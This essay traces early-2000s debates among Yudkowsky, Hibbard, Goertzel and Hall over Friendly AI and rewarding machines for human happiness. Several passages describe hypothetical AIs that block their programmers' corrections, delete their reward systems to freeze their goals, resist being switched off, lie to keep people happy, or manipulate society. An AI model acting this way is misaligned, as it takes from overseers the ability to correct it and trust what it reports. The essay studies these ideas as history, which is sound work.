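# Rival proposals for benevolent superintelligence in the early 2000s, and the disputes over them

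## Friendly AI and its first critics, 2000 to 2002

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute (SIAI), gave the name Friendly AI to a superintelligent machine whose design keeps it benevolent as it improves itself. The institute, a nonprofit founded in 2000 to promote this idea, later renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Two other researchers soon proposed rival designs. Bill Hibbard wanted to reward machines for human happiness and have governments enforce this by law. Ben Goertzel wanted to build them around growth, choice and joy.

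All three men expected machines to surpass human intelligence, an event they called the singularity, and thought the values of those machines would matter enormously to everyone. They disagreed about what those values should be and who could be trusted to choose them.

### The people and the mailing lists

In September 2000, Yudkowsky set aside a long paper on how to build an AI to write what he expected to be a small companion piece on friendliness. It took eight months. Yudkowsky (2001) announced in *"Friendly AI" appears at last!* on 18 April that a first version was circulating for comment. It ran to 740 kilobytes of text, more than twice the length of everything else in the parent paper. The finished work, Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), appeared on 15 June with an endorsement from Goertzel, who called it "the most intelligent writing about AI that I've read in many years."

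Goertzel was then chief technology officer of Webmind. By 2002 he was developing his own AI system, Novamente, and thinking about how to give it morals. Of Yudkowsky's two main critics, only Goertzel was trying to build the kind of machine they were arguing about.

Hibbard came from another field. At the University of Wisconsin–Madison's Space Science and Engineering Center, he wrote software that turns large sets of weather data into three-dimensional animations. His book *Super-Intelligent Machines* came out in 2002.

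They conducted much of their argument on two e-mail lists, SL4 and AGI (short for artificial general intelligence, meaning a machine with the full breadth of human mental abilities). Hibbard (2003) attacked the institute's recommendations in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, which he posted to both lists. The institute replied on both lists, and he answered there. The SL4 members also discussed politics, including testimony before a committee of the US congressman Brad Sherman. No referees reviewed the posts, so the record of the dispute is candid and often loosely worded.

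### Laws, abstention and conscience

In 2000, the most familiar answer to worries about intelligent machines came from fiction. Isaac Asimov first set out his Three Laws of Robotics in full in the 1942 story "Runaround": a robot may not injure a human being or let one come to harm through inaction; it must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law; and it must protect its own existence unless that conflicts with the other two. Yudkowsky complained that almost all existing discussion of the subject ran along these lines, and he thought the laws worthless as engineering. His main objection was that if the rest of the machine's mind treats a rule as foreign, the programmers must add an inhibition to protect the rule, then another to protect the inhibition. Every gain in the machine's intelligence then threatens these protections, because a cleverer machine finds more ways around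 them. He also doubted the laws' content, since a flat ban on killing would condemn a doctor who gives a lethal injection to a dying patient at the patient's own informed request, although such a ban has strong instinctive appeal because any exception might become a loophole. Hibbard also rejected laws for robots and proposed reward instead.

In April 2000, Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, proposed in the magazine *Wired* that humanity should not develop the most dangerous technologies at all. His article, "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us," called this relinquishment and applied it to intelligent machines as well as nanotechnology, the building of devices molecule by molecule. Yudkowsky answered that Joy's "we" did not exist. Even if the United States and most other countries banned AI research, he argued, computers would keep getting cheaper, which would bring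 AI within reach of the governments that had refused to join the ban, then of smaller groups, then of a lone programmer in a basement. He suggested that anyone who believed the world could give up computing should first try to get it to give up nuclear weapons, which have few or no civilian uses. The Singularity Institute later argued that AI's benefits and the competitive advantage it confers would also make a restrictive treaty hard to enforce.

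These are good arguments against a permanent, universal ban but weaker ones against delay. Yudkowsky allowed that holding a technology back could make sense if a few more years without it were worth letting a less scrupulous state or faction develop it first, but he clearly thought they were not. He also wanted AI to arrive before nanotechnology, arguing that a safe AI would do more to reduce the dangers of nanotechnology than safe nanotechnology would do to reduce the dangers of AI. Someone who doubted that safe AI was achievable would have had little reason to accept that order.

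The third answer was to give machines a conscience. J. Storrs Hall, a writer on nanotechnology, made the case at length in *Ethics for Machines* (2000). He began from the same weakness in Asimov's approach that Yudkowsky would attack a year later. Hall argued that if instructions force a robot to treat humans as a special case, a robot smarter than the people who wrote them will reinterpret them or program them away. Such robots will also want to build still smarter robots, and will face the same problem themselves. Hall concluded that the machines need an ethics that is as useful to them as it is to us.

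Hall based that ethics on a theory of how human morality arose. He argued that people are born ready to learn moral codes, much as they are born ready to learn grammar. The codes vary at random and compete. In many situations each person does best by acting selfishly, although everyone would do better if nobody did. A group whose members obey rules against their own interest and common sense will therefore tend to prosper and spread its rules. On this account, a moral code can contain more wisdom than the people who follow it, because it has adapted to long-term effects that none of them understand. Machines left alone might evolve consciences the same way, but Hall did not want to wait while society after society of badly behaved AIs destroyed itself. He thought that people should build the conscience in, and that if they could make machines morally better than themselves, they had a duty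 to do so.

The essay had admirers and critics at the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit with an interest in nanotechnology. Its chairman, Eric Drexler, who also endorsed Yudkowsky's document, strongly recommended the essay in the Foresight Institute's *"Ethics for Machines" paper*. Peter Voss objected, in the Foresight Institute's *Critique of Josh Hall's 'Ethics for Machines'*, that Hall had confused describing morality with prescribing it, and had never justified his underlying standard, the dynamism of the group. The objection has force, because a society of machines could be dynamic by any measure with no humans left in it. Hall trusted that morally superior machines would look after what people value better than people do. They may, but his theory of evolving moral codes does not guarantee it. Hall also did not say how to build a conscience. He conceded that there had been almost no research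 on machine ethics, and that if the moral sense resembles the sense for language, the fifty-year struggle to make computers understand language was a discouraging precedent.

### The 2001 design

*Creating Friendly AI* tried to explain how the machine's mind would have to work, which Hall's essay had not done. Yudkowsky distinguished between subgoals, which a machine pursues only because it predicts that they will lead to something else, and a supergoal, which it pursues for its own sake. A Friendly AI has exactly one supergoal, friendliness, and values everything else it does, including self-improvement, only as a means to that goal. It improves itself because a more capable Friendly AI could do more good, and it has no separate desire for power that friendliness would need to restrain.

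He roughly summarized friendliness for human readers as "the elimination of involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity," and added that the machine should try to fulfill people's requests. He thought the harder problem was building a machine that could correct its own goals, which it would need to do because programmers were nearly certain to get some of them wrong.

An ordinary goal-seeking machine would refuse to be corrected. If it has three supergoals and a programmer tries to delete the third, it predicts that its future self will work toward all three only if it blocks the change, so it blocks it. Yudkowsky proposed making the machine uncertain about its supergoals. It would treat them as hypotheses about what friendliness is, assign each a probability, and count whatever the programmers said as evidence. A correction would then help the machine pursue its goal by giving it better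 information about what that goal is.

Yudkowsky thought uncertainty alone was not enough. He gave the example of an imaginary machine that is told by its programmer to love its parents and starts turning the universe into copies of the programmer. When the programmer protests and patches the system, the machine decides that its true goal is to maximize his satisfaction with it, and offers to rewire his brain. To prevent this, Yudkowsky wanted the AI to regard its entire goal system as the product of a chain of causes that began with its makers' intentions. The AI would treat anything that broke the chain, such as a typing error, a faulty line of code or a bit of memory flipped by radiation, as a mistake and correct it. The intentions that counted were those of a sane and well-informed programmer, which might differ from what the programmer said on a given day. Ultimately, the AI was to base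 its values on traits that nearly all humans share, so that it would not matter which team had built it.

None of this had been built. Yudkowsky called his conclusions about this last layer "very tentative," and the scheme required a machine that could understand what people mean, which nobody in 2001 could make. He did not consider this a flaw, because he reasoned that any AI powerful enough to be dangerous would be able to learn what friendliness is. He saw the problem specific to his field as building an AI that would want to learn it.

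Goertzel's enthusiasm had limits. In a 2002 essay, he wrote that he and Yudkowsky had roughly the same goal but rather different means, and he described Yudkowsky's approach as the artificial creation of a hierarchy of values. He proposed to combine explicit programming with teaching through experience in his own system, so that the machine would acquire its values partly in the way a child does.

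### How fast the change would come

Yudkowsky built his design for a hard takeoff, in which an AI goes from roughly human ability or less to superintelligence within weeks at most and perhaps within hours. He expected this speed because an AI able to rewrite its own code could use each improvement to find the next, without waiting for human help. He contrasted a hard takeoff with a slow takeoff, in which an AI needs months or years to surpass human ability. A soft takeoff is more gradual still, taking years or decades, and leaves society time to respond.

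Yudkowsky gave two independent reasons for planning on this basis. The first was that the designer of an AI should be cautious in the way engineers are. Investors in a toll bridge play safe by assuming half the expected traffic, while its engineers play safe by assuming ten times the expected traffic, most of it in fifteen-ton trucks. The second was that he thought a very rapid takeoff was the most likely outcome. The closest thing to a precedent was Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that contained rules for rewriting its own rules, but Yudkowsky admitted that it had no general intelligence and fell far short of what he had in mind.

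The assumption of a hard takeoff affected nearly everything else. In a hard takeoff, nobody gets the chance to shut down a flawed first version, so the builders must avoid any irreversible error. A machine vastly stronger than everyone else also has no reason to bargain, because it doesn't need their cooperation. This is a problem for Hall, whose case for machine morality rests on what happens among many creatures of limited power who have to live together. In a later book chapter, *The Age of Virtuous Machines*, Hall countered the hard takeoff view with his own expectation that AIs would grow more moral as they grew more intelligent, as he believed humans had done.

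Hibbard's reliance on legislation was similarly vulnerable to a fast takeoff. A parliament needs years to pass a law and set up inspectors, so in a takeoff lasting a week, only safeguards already built into the machine would matter. According to Hibbard, Goertzel suggested during the 2003 exchanges that different expectations about speed were a key to the dispute.

### Learning from reward

Hibbard and Yudkowsky also understood intelligence differently. Hibbard saw it as reinforcement learning, in which reward makes a behavior more likely and punishment makes it less likely. A man teaching himself to bake bread without a recipe, for example, might switch to a new flour, knead for longer than usual and leave the dough to rise overnight. If the loaf tastes excellent, the taste is his reward, but he cannot tell which of the changes earned it. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem,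 and it gets worse as more time and more actions come between an action and its result.

Hibbard held that a creature that learns from reward develops the power to reason because it needs to solve the credit assignment problem, which means working out which of its actions led to the reward. A baker who wants to know why one loaf came out well, for example, could bake dozens more and change one thing at a time. It is much quicker to find out what yeast does to dough and trace the good loaf back to its cause, but this requires a model of how the world works. Hibbard therefore thought that Yudkowsky had started in the wrong place. *Creating Friendly AI* describes a mind that weighs evidence by the rules of probability, and Hibbard granted that this has an important role in intelligence but denied that it was enough to produce intelligence.

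Yudkowsky had considered reward and tried to do without it. In his design, every action comes with a prediction that it will serve some further goal. If a baking machine leaves its dough overnight and the loaf turns out bad, that is evidence that the prediction was false, so the machine stops leaving dough overnight. It can learn this without a separate system of pleasure and pain, and its supergoal, which is what it is ultimately trying to achieve, stays the same.

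A machine of Hibbard's kind learns to do whatever brings reward and has no supergoal in that sense. The choice of reward, which he called the machine's reinforcement values, therefore has to serve the same purpose as the supergoal in Yudkowsky's design, and Hibbard chose human happiness.

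## Hibbard's 2001 proposal: rewarding machines for human happiness

Hibbard put this choice into print in February 2001, two months before Yudkowsky announced his paper on friendliness. Hibbard's *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001) took up three pages of the magazine *Computer Graphics*, in a column that normally covered turning data into pictures. He had a reason to change the subject, because the inventor Ray Kurzweil had spoken about intelligent machines at the previous year's Siggraph, a large computer graphics conference, and the talk was so popular that the organizers invited him back the next day.

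The column condensed a book Hibbard was drafting, titled *Götterdämmerung* ("twilight of the gods") after Wagner's opera. In 2002 he published the finished book, *Super-Intelligent Machines*, and a four-page conference paper, *Emotions Versus Laws as the Keys to the Ethical Design of Intelligent Machines*. In *The Reductionist Apocalypse*, a dated list of his writings, Hibbard described the column as defining his basic position. He had redesigned the scheme by September 2012, when he added a note about the column's error.

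### One mind in touch with everyone

Hibbard expected intelligent machines within about 100 years and thought Kurzweil's prediction of about 30 too optimistic. His 2002 book gave much the same estimate, "within the next century or so," as he recalled in an interview with Luke Muehlhauser, *Bill Hibbard on Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015). His confidence came from neuroscience. Injuries to particular parts of the brain cause particular mental problems, and scans show particular parts at work during particular activities. If the brain did not explain the mind, he argued, these correlations would be coincidences, which he found absurd. And if minds have physical explanations, people will eventually learn to build them.

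Hibbard expected that people would also learn to build bigger machine minds. The highest IQ on record is about 200, only twice the average, whereas the largest trucks, ships and computers are hundreds or thousands of times larger than average. He expected machine minds to vary as much as ships do. IQ tests compare people with other people, so an IQ in the millions would mean little. He proposed instead to measure a mind by how many people it can know well. He put the human limit at about 200 and thought machines would know millions or billions.

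Hibbard thought that economics would favor a machine that knew everybody. He expected intelligent machines to develop in Internet servers, where their owners could pay for them by selling services. He relied on Metcalfe's law, a rule of thumb that the value of a network grows with the square of the number of people on it, which gives people a reason to leave smaller networks for the largest. He therefore expected a near-monopoly, in which one or a few minds would talk with billions of people at once. Such a mind could introduce each person to their ideal mate. It would also be an almost infallible investor, although he expected the stock market to disappear once nobody needed to work.

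The same knowledge made the machine dangerous. Hibbard called the real threat its ability to manipulate society in ways that people would never understand, because it could follow the dealings of billions of people in a single thought. In the first chapter of *Götterdämmerung* (2001), he wrote that people would understand the machine's mind about as well as pets understand human minds, and that the machine would become their new god. Hibbard's machine gains its power largely by getting to know everyone, rather than by rewriting its own code as Yudkowsky's does.

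Hibbard expected machines much more intelligent than humans to arrive shortly after the first conscious one, because intelligent machines would help with the engineering. Their makers would need to settle the machines' values before that happened.

### Laws need judges

Hibbard objected to Asimov's laws because somebody has to interpret them. Suppose a robot that must not let a human come to harm lives with a man who smokes. It could take his cigarettes away, or decide that bullying him would be a harm too. The law does not settle the matter, and no rewording would settle every case like it. Human societies rely on judges for this. Hibbard argued that if intelligent machines judge their own cases, the laws no longer protect anyone, and that if humans judge the cases, they will face a flood of problems beyond human understanding. In the column, he worried about "a super-intelligent lawyer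 looking for loopholes."

Hibbard compared the laws to expert systems, programs that try to reproduce a specialist's skill with a long list of rules. A medical program might have a rule that a patient with a certain fever and blood count probably has a certain infection. He thought nobody could produce real intelligence this way, because the world is too complicated for any fixed set of rules, and he expected rules for good behavior to fail for the same reason. Judging a hard case takes intelligence, and a mind has to learn how to do it. Since he believed that minds learn from reward, he concluded that designers should focus on what the machine finds rewarding. He called the machine's basic rewards and punishments its emotions.

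This is a strong argument against relying on a list of rules. But it does not show that rewarding happiness avoids the problem, because "happiness" is as open to interpretation as "harm," and the machine still has to determine whether the smoker is better off without his cigarettes. Hibbard's answer was to let the smoker decide. Democracy is based on the idea that people are the best judges of their own interests, he wrote, and a machine rewarded for their happiness would be based on the same idea.

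### Teaching a machine to love people

Hibbard defined love as wanting people to be happy and to prosper, and he wanted machines to love everyone unconditionally. He thought engineers could begin with a fairly simple machine, the happiness recognizer, that learns to recognize happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. He wrote that building it "should not be difficult," and he did not describe the training. The usual method would be to show a program many recordings that people have labeled as happy or unhappy, and to adjust it until its answers match the labels.

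The engineers would then hard-wire what the recognizer had learned into a much more capable machine. This machine would like human happiness without having to learn to, just as babies like food and warmth. Human happiness would reward it and unhappiness would punish it, and all its behavior would develop from those rewards and punishments. If it hid the smoker's cigarettes, for example, his scowl would make it less likely to hide them again.

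The arrangement lets the machine learn almost any behavior while its innate values stay the same. This protects people from a machine that learns to stop caring about them. It also preserves the recognizer's mistakes, because the more capable machine will keep pursuing whatever the simple one classified as happiness. Neither the column nor the conference paper includes a way to correct such mistakes, a problem that took up much of Yudkowsky's effort that same year. This omission left Hibbard open to Yudkowsky's later charge that the machine would fill the world with tiny smiling faces.

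A machine that judged happiness only by people's present expressions would soon learn to hand out cigarettes. To prevent this, Hibbard wanted it to predict how happy people would be in the future. A smoker's illness may come thirty years after the cigarettes, with thousands of other actions in between, so the machine faces an extreme version of the credit assignment problem. Hibbard pointed out that neuroscientists had found a mechanism in animal brains that solves the problem when the delay between an action and its reward is short and predictable. A mind that can imagine events can shorten any delay, because it can run through thirty years of smoking in a moment and connect the illness with the cigarettes as if one had directly followed the other.

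Hibbard called this a simulator, and he believed that consciousness is one. A chess player who thinks through a line of play is learning from a game that never took place. He had set out the theory in April 2002 on a poster, *Why Are We Conscious?*, for a conference on consciousness. The machine would have to simulate people dealing with each other, in great detail and enormous numbers. He mentioned in the column that investors already used learning programs to forecast securities prices, as evidence that machines could learn to make some kind of prediction.

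The column also suggested that the machine could predict people's health and wealth and value those for their own sake. This conflicts with letting people judge their own interests. If the machine values the smoker's health for its own sake, it has a reason to overrule him even when he would be happier smoking to the end of his life. The conference paper mentions only happiness, which avoids the conflict but leaves open how heavily a machine should weigh the distant future. Hibbard expected machines to balance immediate pleasure against long-term happiness much as humans do for themselves. Smokers show how badly humans can do this, and at this stage he did not propose a specific weighting.

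Hibbard left the rest to education. The first intelligent machines would have to learn most of what they knew from humans, and because human happiness would be their reward, they would want to please their teachers and make good students. Besides facts, they would acquire new emotions derived from their innate ones and learn to balance them. Most importantly, they would learn what to do when people's interests conflict, as when a smoker's pleasure makes the person next to him miserable. For this reason, Hibbard wanted the teachers to be "sane people with good will toward other humans."

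The recognizer can detect that one man is happy and his neighbor is not, but it cannot determine which of them should give way, so the machine would have to learn that from these teachers. Their views would then shape how it settled disputes among the billions of people it was in contact with. Hibbard gave no test for the teachers' sanity or good will in the paper, and did not indicate who would apply one. Yudkowsky had also relied on sane programmers, but he hoped that the choice of programmers would eventually stop mattering.

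### The trouble with an average

Hibbard warned in the column against reducing the machine's values to a single number, such as the average happiness of all humans. A machine that tried to maximize the average, he wrote, might learn behavior that causes the deaths of unhappy people. He gave no figures, but suppose nine people score 8 out of 10 for happiness and a tenth scores 1. The average is 7.3. If the unhappy person dies, the average rises to 8, and the machine's reward rises with it, even though no one is happier.

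Adding the scores together instead of averaging them seems to solve this only when every score is positive, as here, where the death lowers the total from 73 to 72. But Hibbard's machine is punished for unhappiness as well as rewarded for happiness, so a very unhappy person ought to count as a negative number. If 5 is the neutral point, each of the nine happy people contributes +3 and the unhappy one contributes −4. The total is now 23, and the death raises it to 27. The flaw can therefore appear with totals as well as averages, whenever a machine gains by removing a person's score from the calculation.

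Hibbard addressed this by modeling the machine on a mother, who values each of her children and puts her energy where they need it. This gives the right answer for the group of ten, because a good mother would spend most of her time on the child who scores 1 and would not regard that child's death as an improvement in the family's average.

The comparison gives no formula, however, and many cases need one. Suppose the machine can raise the unhappy person from 1 to 3, but only by taking one point from each of the other nine. The average falls from 7.3 to 6.6. Mothers would disagree about that trade, and more would refuse it if the unhappy child gained only half a point. Hibbard had good reason to reject the average, but a machine that learns from reward must still rank outcomes, which requires weighing one person's gain against another's loss. Either its designers must build those weights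 into the reward or its teachers must supply them.

In *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2005) later proposed that machines should try to maximize the happiness of the least happy people, a principle he adapted from the philosopher John Rawls. He also suggested that people should still count after death, at the lowest possible score. In the group of ten, killing the unhappy person would then lower the worst score from 1 to 0, so the machine would have no reason to do it.

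Taken literally, though, the two proposals do not work together. Once anyone has died of any cause, the worst score stays at 0 no matter what the machine does for the living. Hibbard noticed a related problem with people who cannot be consoled, since a machine focused on the least happy might neglect everyone else. He hoped a superintelligence could console anyone.

### A machine without an ego

Hibbard wanted the machine to have no values in its own interest. Natural selection made humans and animals selfish, but he saw no need for engineers to do the same to machines. He worried that because people would not be able to follow the machine's thoughts, they could never work out how far any interests of its own were influencing what it did for them.

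Hibbard applied this even to love. People who love someone usually want to be with them, and a machine with the same wish might force its company on people who prefer to be alone. He suggested rewarding the machine when people want to be with it, so that it would try to attract them rather than impose itself. This would discourage the machine from intruding, but it would do less to prevent it from making itself irresistible, and Hibbard himself expected a superintelligent machine to be extremely good at manipulating people.

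Hibbard accepted that the machine would develop some interests of its own. A machine that wants to make people happy will find that a more accurate simulator helps it do so, and will therefore want to improve its simulator. He considered such interests safe because they derive from human interests and are "hence subordinate" to them. Yudkowsky had treated self-improvement in much the same way.

The reasoning is sound as long as the machine is right about what makes people happy. A machine that values computers only as a means to human happiness has no reason to take computers that people need more. But if it mistakenly predicts that everyone will be miserable without it, it has a reason to stop them from switching it off, even though it places no value on its own survival. In 2005, Hibbard added that a machine should increase its computing resources only when its simulations predict a net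 gain in human happiness. This restricts when the machine can acquire more computers, but the restriction still depends on the machine's own predictions.

Hibbard also thought that people would be responsible for the happiness of the machines they made. He cited Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein*, in which a scientist creates a living being and abandons it to misery. But he thought it was too dangerous to let machines pursue their own happiness, because they might achieve it at human expense. He hoped they would be happy regardless, since the Dalai Lama teaches that love for others and a lack of self-interest lead to happiness. The Dalai Lama was advising humans, though, and Hibbard stressed in the same passage of the column that machines would not have human natures.

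### Human minds in machines

Hibbard was at least as worried about superintelligent humans. In his Siggraph talk, Kurzweil had described swarms of microscopic robots that travel through the blood to every neuron in the brain and connect it to machines. Hibbard thought such connections would let people extend or copy their minds into machines, and that people would want to do this to gain greater intelligence and an indefinite life span.

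But humans do not love all other humans. Hibbard believed that their selfishness is tolerable partly because they all have roughly the same intelligence. If some people moved into machines and became thousands of times more intelligent, they would have everyone else completely at their mercy. He feared genetic engineering for the same reason. He expected scientists to learn how to breed more intelligent humans before they could build superintelligent machines, and thought increasing people's intelligence would be much easier than removing their selfishness. In the conference paper, he called the pressure to increase human intelligence this way the greatest danger facing humanity.

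The roboticist Hans Moravec had imagined a future in which people who have moved into machines compete in space, under a ban on returning to Earth. Hibbard thought nobody could enforce the ban forever. He also doubted that any society would forbid people to move into machines, since most of its members would eventually want to. He proposed instead that people be allowed to move only into machines with a hard-wired love for all humans, including those who had stayed behind. People would bring their selfish and hostile emotions with them, but the machine would constantly punish those emotions until the person unlearned them. He wanted society to make this condition part of its basic rules, just as he wanted the law to require love for all humans in machines that had never been human.

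The condition holds every very powerful mind to the same standard, but it takes more from a human than from a machine that never had selfish emotions. Hibbard conceded that human minds would not be themselves without these emotions, so the long life promised by the bargain might go to somebody kinder instead of the person who accepted it. But he wrote that humans are xenophobic and genocidal, probably because of the apes they evolved from, and that moving into machines might be their opportunity to become better.

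## Where a machine's values come from: the exchanges of 2002 and 2003

In December 2002, Hibbard told the SL4 list that designers could keep superintelligent machines safe by using human happiness to reinforce the machines' behavior. Yudkowsky replied that his own design had no reinforcement "the way you're describing," so he did not see how anyone could implement the proposal in a Friendly AI.

Yudkowsky and Hibbard wrote under the title "FAI and SSSM." SSSM stands for the Standard Social Science Model, the view that the human mind starts out nearly empty and that upbringing and culture fill it. Yudkowsky thought Hibbard held this view and recommended that he read *The Blank Slate*, the psychologist Steven Pinker's attack on it. In *Re: FAI and SSSM*, Hibbard (2002) answered that he had heard Pinker lecture on the subject in Wisconsin and had based his own ideas about selfishness largely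 on an earlier Pinker book. With that cleared up, they turned to what a machine would do with a reward system once it could rewrite itself.

### A machine that can delete its reward system

Yudkowsky argued that a simple reinforcement system would "short out" as soon as it could modify itself. Suppose a household machine has learned from its owner's smiles that music is good, and playing music has become one of its goals. If the owner tires of music and frowns, the reward system would weaken that goal. But the machine protects its current goals, like the goal-seeking machine that resists its programmers' corrections, so it would delete the reward system and keep playing music.

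Hibbard suspected that Yudkowsky was imagining a crude learner with no model of the world. Yudkowsky (2002) replied the same day that he had assumed a full model, good enough for the machine to imagine actions that nobody had ever rewarded, and that the machine would still freeze its goals. Humans don't do this, he thought, because they treat a moral argument as a claim that could be true or false, and so can conclude that their present goals are wrong.

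The next day, Hibbard (2002) accepted that the machine would protect its values and called this an advantage. The machine would predict how each change to itself would affect human happiness and refuse the harmful ones, which would lock it into serving people. Goertzel had worried that a machine's values would instead drift as it changed. Hibbard admitted that nobody could prove values wouldn't drift, but asked whether any sane mother would alter her brain so that she no longer loved her children.

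Yudkowsky and Hibbard were describing different machines. Reward changes what the machine wants in Yudkowsky's example, whereas Hibbard's machine always wants people to be happy, and reward changes only how it tries to make them happy. Music was never its goal, so it has every reason to learn from its owner's frown. Hibbard's design therefore withstands this objection, but only because the machine keeps its original value. In the same message, Yudkowsky asked how the design would recover if that value was wrong because its programmers had made philosophical errors.

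Yudkowsky's best guess was that "good" meant people getting what they want, however they choose to define it. He added that he might be mistaken, and wanted a design that allowed for that. Hibbard saw no conflict between this and happiness, because "Getting what I want makes me happy." That is often true, but a man who wants to know whether his wife is unfaithful may be miserable when he finds out, and a machine rewarded for his happiness would have a reason to lie to him.

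As for errors, Hibbard referred Yudkowsky to two sections of his book, on failures and on mental illness in machines. He also wanted society to move slowly toward letting a machine get to know billions of people, because a malfunction would be most dangerous at that stage. This is sensible advice, but it works only if people notice the error while they can still do something about it.

Yudkowsky and Hibbard also disagreed about how much morality a machine could pick up on its own. Yudkowsky held that human altruism came from a peculiar evolutionary history, in which people who were imperfect liars argued about one another's motives. Machines would not share that history, so their makers would have to transfer the results to them directly. Hibbard replied that all human ethics ultimately rests on emotions, which social life then modifies. In his view, a machine that valued human happiness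 would develop its own ethics in the same way, by dealing with humans.

### Friendliness without definitions

Hibbard returned to the subject in his critique of May 2003. The first of its four points concerned politics, and the rest concerned the design. In the second, he complained that the institute's guidelines asked for a machine that would learn its own supergoal but did not define the words meant to guide it, such as "valid," "good," "mistaken" and "programmers' intentions." He found no rigorous standards in the longer documents behind the guidelines either. He warned that wealthy organizations could give the words whatever meaning suited them.

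Third, he argued that only a superintelligence could apply the institute's definition of friendliness. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky had divided each human mind into three layers: the complex traits that practically all humans share; abilities and emotional strengths, which vary from person to person along a bell curve; and the individual's own beliefs and memories. The AI was to ignore the third layer of its programmers' minds and combine the first two across all of humanity.

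Yudkowsky expected selfishness to mostly cancel out in this combination, because each person's selfishness favors someone different, and altruism to add up, because people's ideas of it overlap. He compared the difference to that between ordinary light and a laser. He also addressed disagreements about fairness itself. If one child wants a whole candy bar and another wants to split it evenly, he wrote, giving the first child three-quarters is not a fair compromise. If 95 percent of humanity considers an even split fair, the few who each think they deserve everything do not change the result.

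A machine would need to know most humans extremely well to do any of this. Hibbard asked what would guide it during the long period when it was still learning about them, and found that the institute had left this to the "programmers." This criticism was slightly unfair, since Yudkowsky had also called for an interim version of friendliness, based on people's wishes, for the machine to use until it had worked out the final one. But he had not specified how the machine would recognize a wish at that early stage.

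Yudkowsky (2003), in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, conceded on 10 May that his theory was "confessedly incomplete" and said he found this alarming. He wrote that a finished theory would have to be stated entirely in terms of things in the outside world, information that reaches the AI's senses, and computations the AI knows how to perform. He also agreed that the theory would not be finished until it specified how to teach the AI. He did not want the AI to act in the world until it had grown up. If it had to act before then, it should do what its programmer said, though perhaps it could have a veto, because the programmer would understand both morality and the world better at that stage.

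The following day, Hibbard (2003) agreed that young machines should have limited senses and powers, but pointed out that this one would need access to large numbers of humans to find out what they have in common. The two requirements conflict, although a machine could presumably learn a lot about people from books and recordings before anyone let it act.

Hibbard's happiness recognizer comes closer than Yudkowsky's definition to meeting the standard Yudkowsky had just set. It computes something from sights and sounds, and engineers could at least start building it. Hibbard's complaint about undefined words was also fair, and he later acknowledged in *SIAI CV critique* that the institute's next theory had removed the ambiguity. But a definition can be precise enough for a computer and still pick out the wrong thing, and this mistake worried Yudkowsky most. He was less afraid of people who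 deliberately chose bad definitions than of people whose machine didn't do what they thought they had told it to do.

### A thunderstorm without pain

In his fourth point, Hibbard objected that Bayesian reasoning, which uses the rules of probability to revise beliefs in light of new evidence, cannot produce intelligence without sensory experience and reinforcement learning. Yudkowsky answered that reinforcement learning emerges from Bayesian reasoning, "not the other way around," and cited a passage in his 2001 document.

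In that passage, Yudkowsky imagined an AI whose goal is to make a loud noise, and which has a camera, a microphone and control of a computer screen. During a thunderstorm, it observes that flashes of light come before thunder, and becomes 80 percent confident that flashes cause noise. If they do, it expects a flash to work 95 percent of the time. It can make a flash by lighting up the screen, which subtracts 1 point from its score, while a loud noise adds 100. Before subtracting that point, the expected value of trying is 0.80 × 0.95 × 100, or 76 points, so the AI lights up the screen, but no noise follows.

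In 76 of 100 equally likely worlds, the theory is true and the flash makes a noise. In 4, the theory is true but the flash fails, and in the other 20 the theory is false and nothing happens. The silence rules out the first 76. The theory is true in only 4 of the 24 left, so the AI's confidence in it drops from 80 percent to about 17. Another flash is now worth roughly 16 points, so the AI tries again. After a second silence, its confidence is about 1 percent and a flash is worth slightly less than the 1 point the AI loses by making it, so the AI stops without needing anything like pain to discourage it.

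Hibbard objected that the passage described a Bayesian way of doing reinforcement learning and did not show that reinforcement learning emerges from Bayesian reasoning. He argued that brains evolved to learn from reward first and to reason later. In December he had given the example of chess, where a beginner may consider as many possible moves as a master, but the master plans with larger patterns learned from many earlier games.

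However, the history of brains does not settle which an engineer should build first, and Yudkowsky had admitted in December that he had never tried to work out whether planning could emerge from reinforcement. The thunderstorm example does not show where the 100 points come from, and somebody has to decide a machine's goals whether it learns by Bayes's rule or by reward. Yudkowsky deliberately set aside the source of the points, suggesting in a footnote that perhaps a programmer had chosen the noise as an intellectual challenge.

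Hibbard also clarified his fourth point. The guidelines called for an AI that would examine the chain of causes behind its own goals. He thought that any sufficiently intelligent machine would model its own origins anyway and judge them by whatever values it had. The institute was trying to ensure safety by controlling the machine's thoughts. In his view, designers should make sure the machine reasons accurately and has good teachers, and otherwise focus on its values.

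### Values from other values

Durant Schoon, another participant in the discussion, objected to this division of labor. On 14 May, Schoon (2003) asked what would happen if somebody tampered with the values. A machine whose programmer had fixed its values would simply follow the altered version, but a machine that understood why it had been given its values could work them out again from what it knew about people and the world. It would also need this ability when it designed its successor, because somebody would have to choose the successor's values, and Schoon wanted the most capable thinker available to do it, which would eventually be the AI.

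Hibbard (2003) replied two days later that this would not work, "because values can only be derived from other values." Suppose the machine is comparing two sets of values for its successor, one that puts honesty above comfort and one that does the reverse. It can predict in great detail what the world would be like under each, but to prefer either world it must already value something. Hibbard thought words such as "valid" and "good" in the institute's guidelines brought in values of this kind without stating them.

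He was right, and Yudkowsky had largely said so himself in 2001. Yudkowsky wrote then that he would have liked an objective morality, "a Meaning of Life that can be explained to a rock." A mind that started with no preferences could follow the argument for such a morality and end up friendly. But he could not be sure that any such argument existed. He conceded that without one, an AI that lost its entire moral philosophy could not recover it from a record of what its programmers had said, because it would no longer have a reason to care what they said.

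But a machine that has lost one value is much better off than one that has lost them all. Yudkowsky planned for the AI to judge each of its values against the whole set. A person who believes in fairness but dislikes foreigners can use that belief to recognize the dislike as a prejudice and try to get rid of it. Schoon's machine could repair itself in the same way if the tampering had left enough of its values intact. Hibbard's principle rules out deriving values from facts alone, but it allows a machine to correct some of its values using others.

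The principle also doesn't favor human happiness over any other starting value. Schoon had mentioned HAL, the murderous computer in the film *2001*, as an example of a machine that did not understand values deeply enough. Hibbard answered that HAL's trouble was that it valued its own life above the crew's. By that description, HAL has a definite starting value, though a terrible one.

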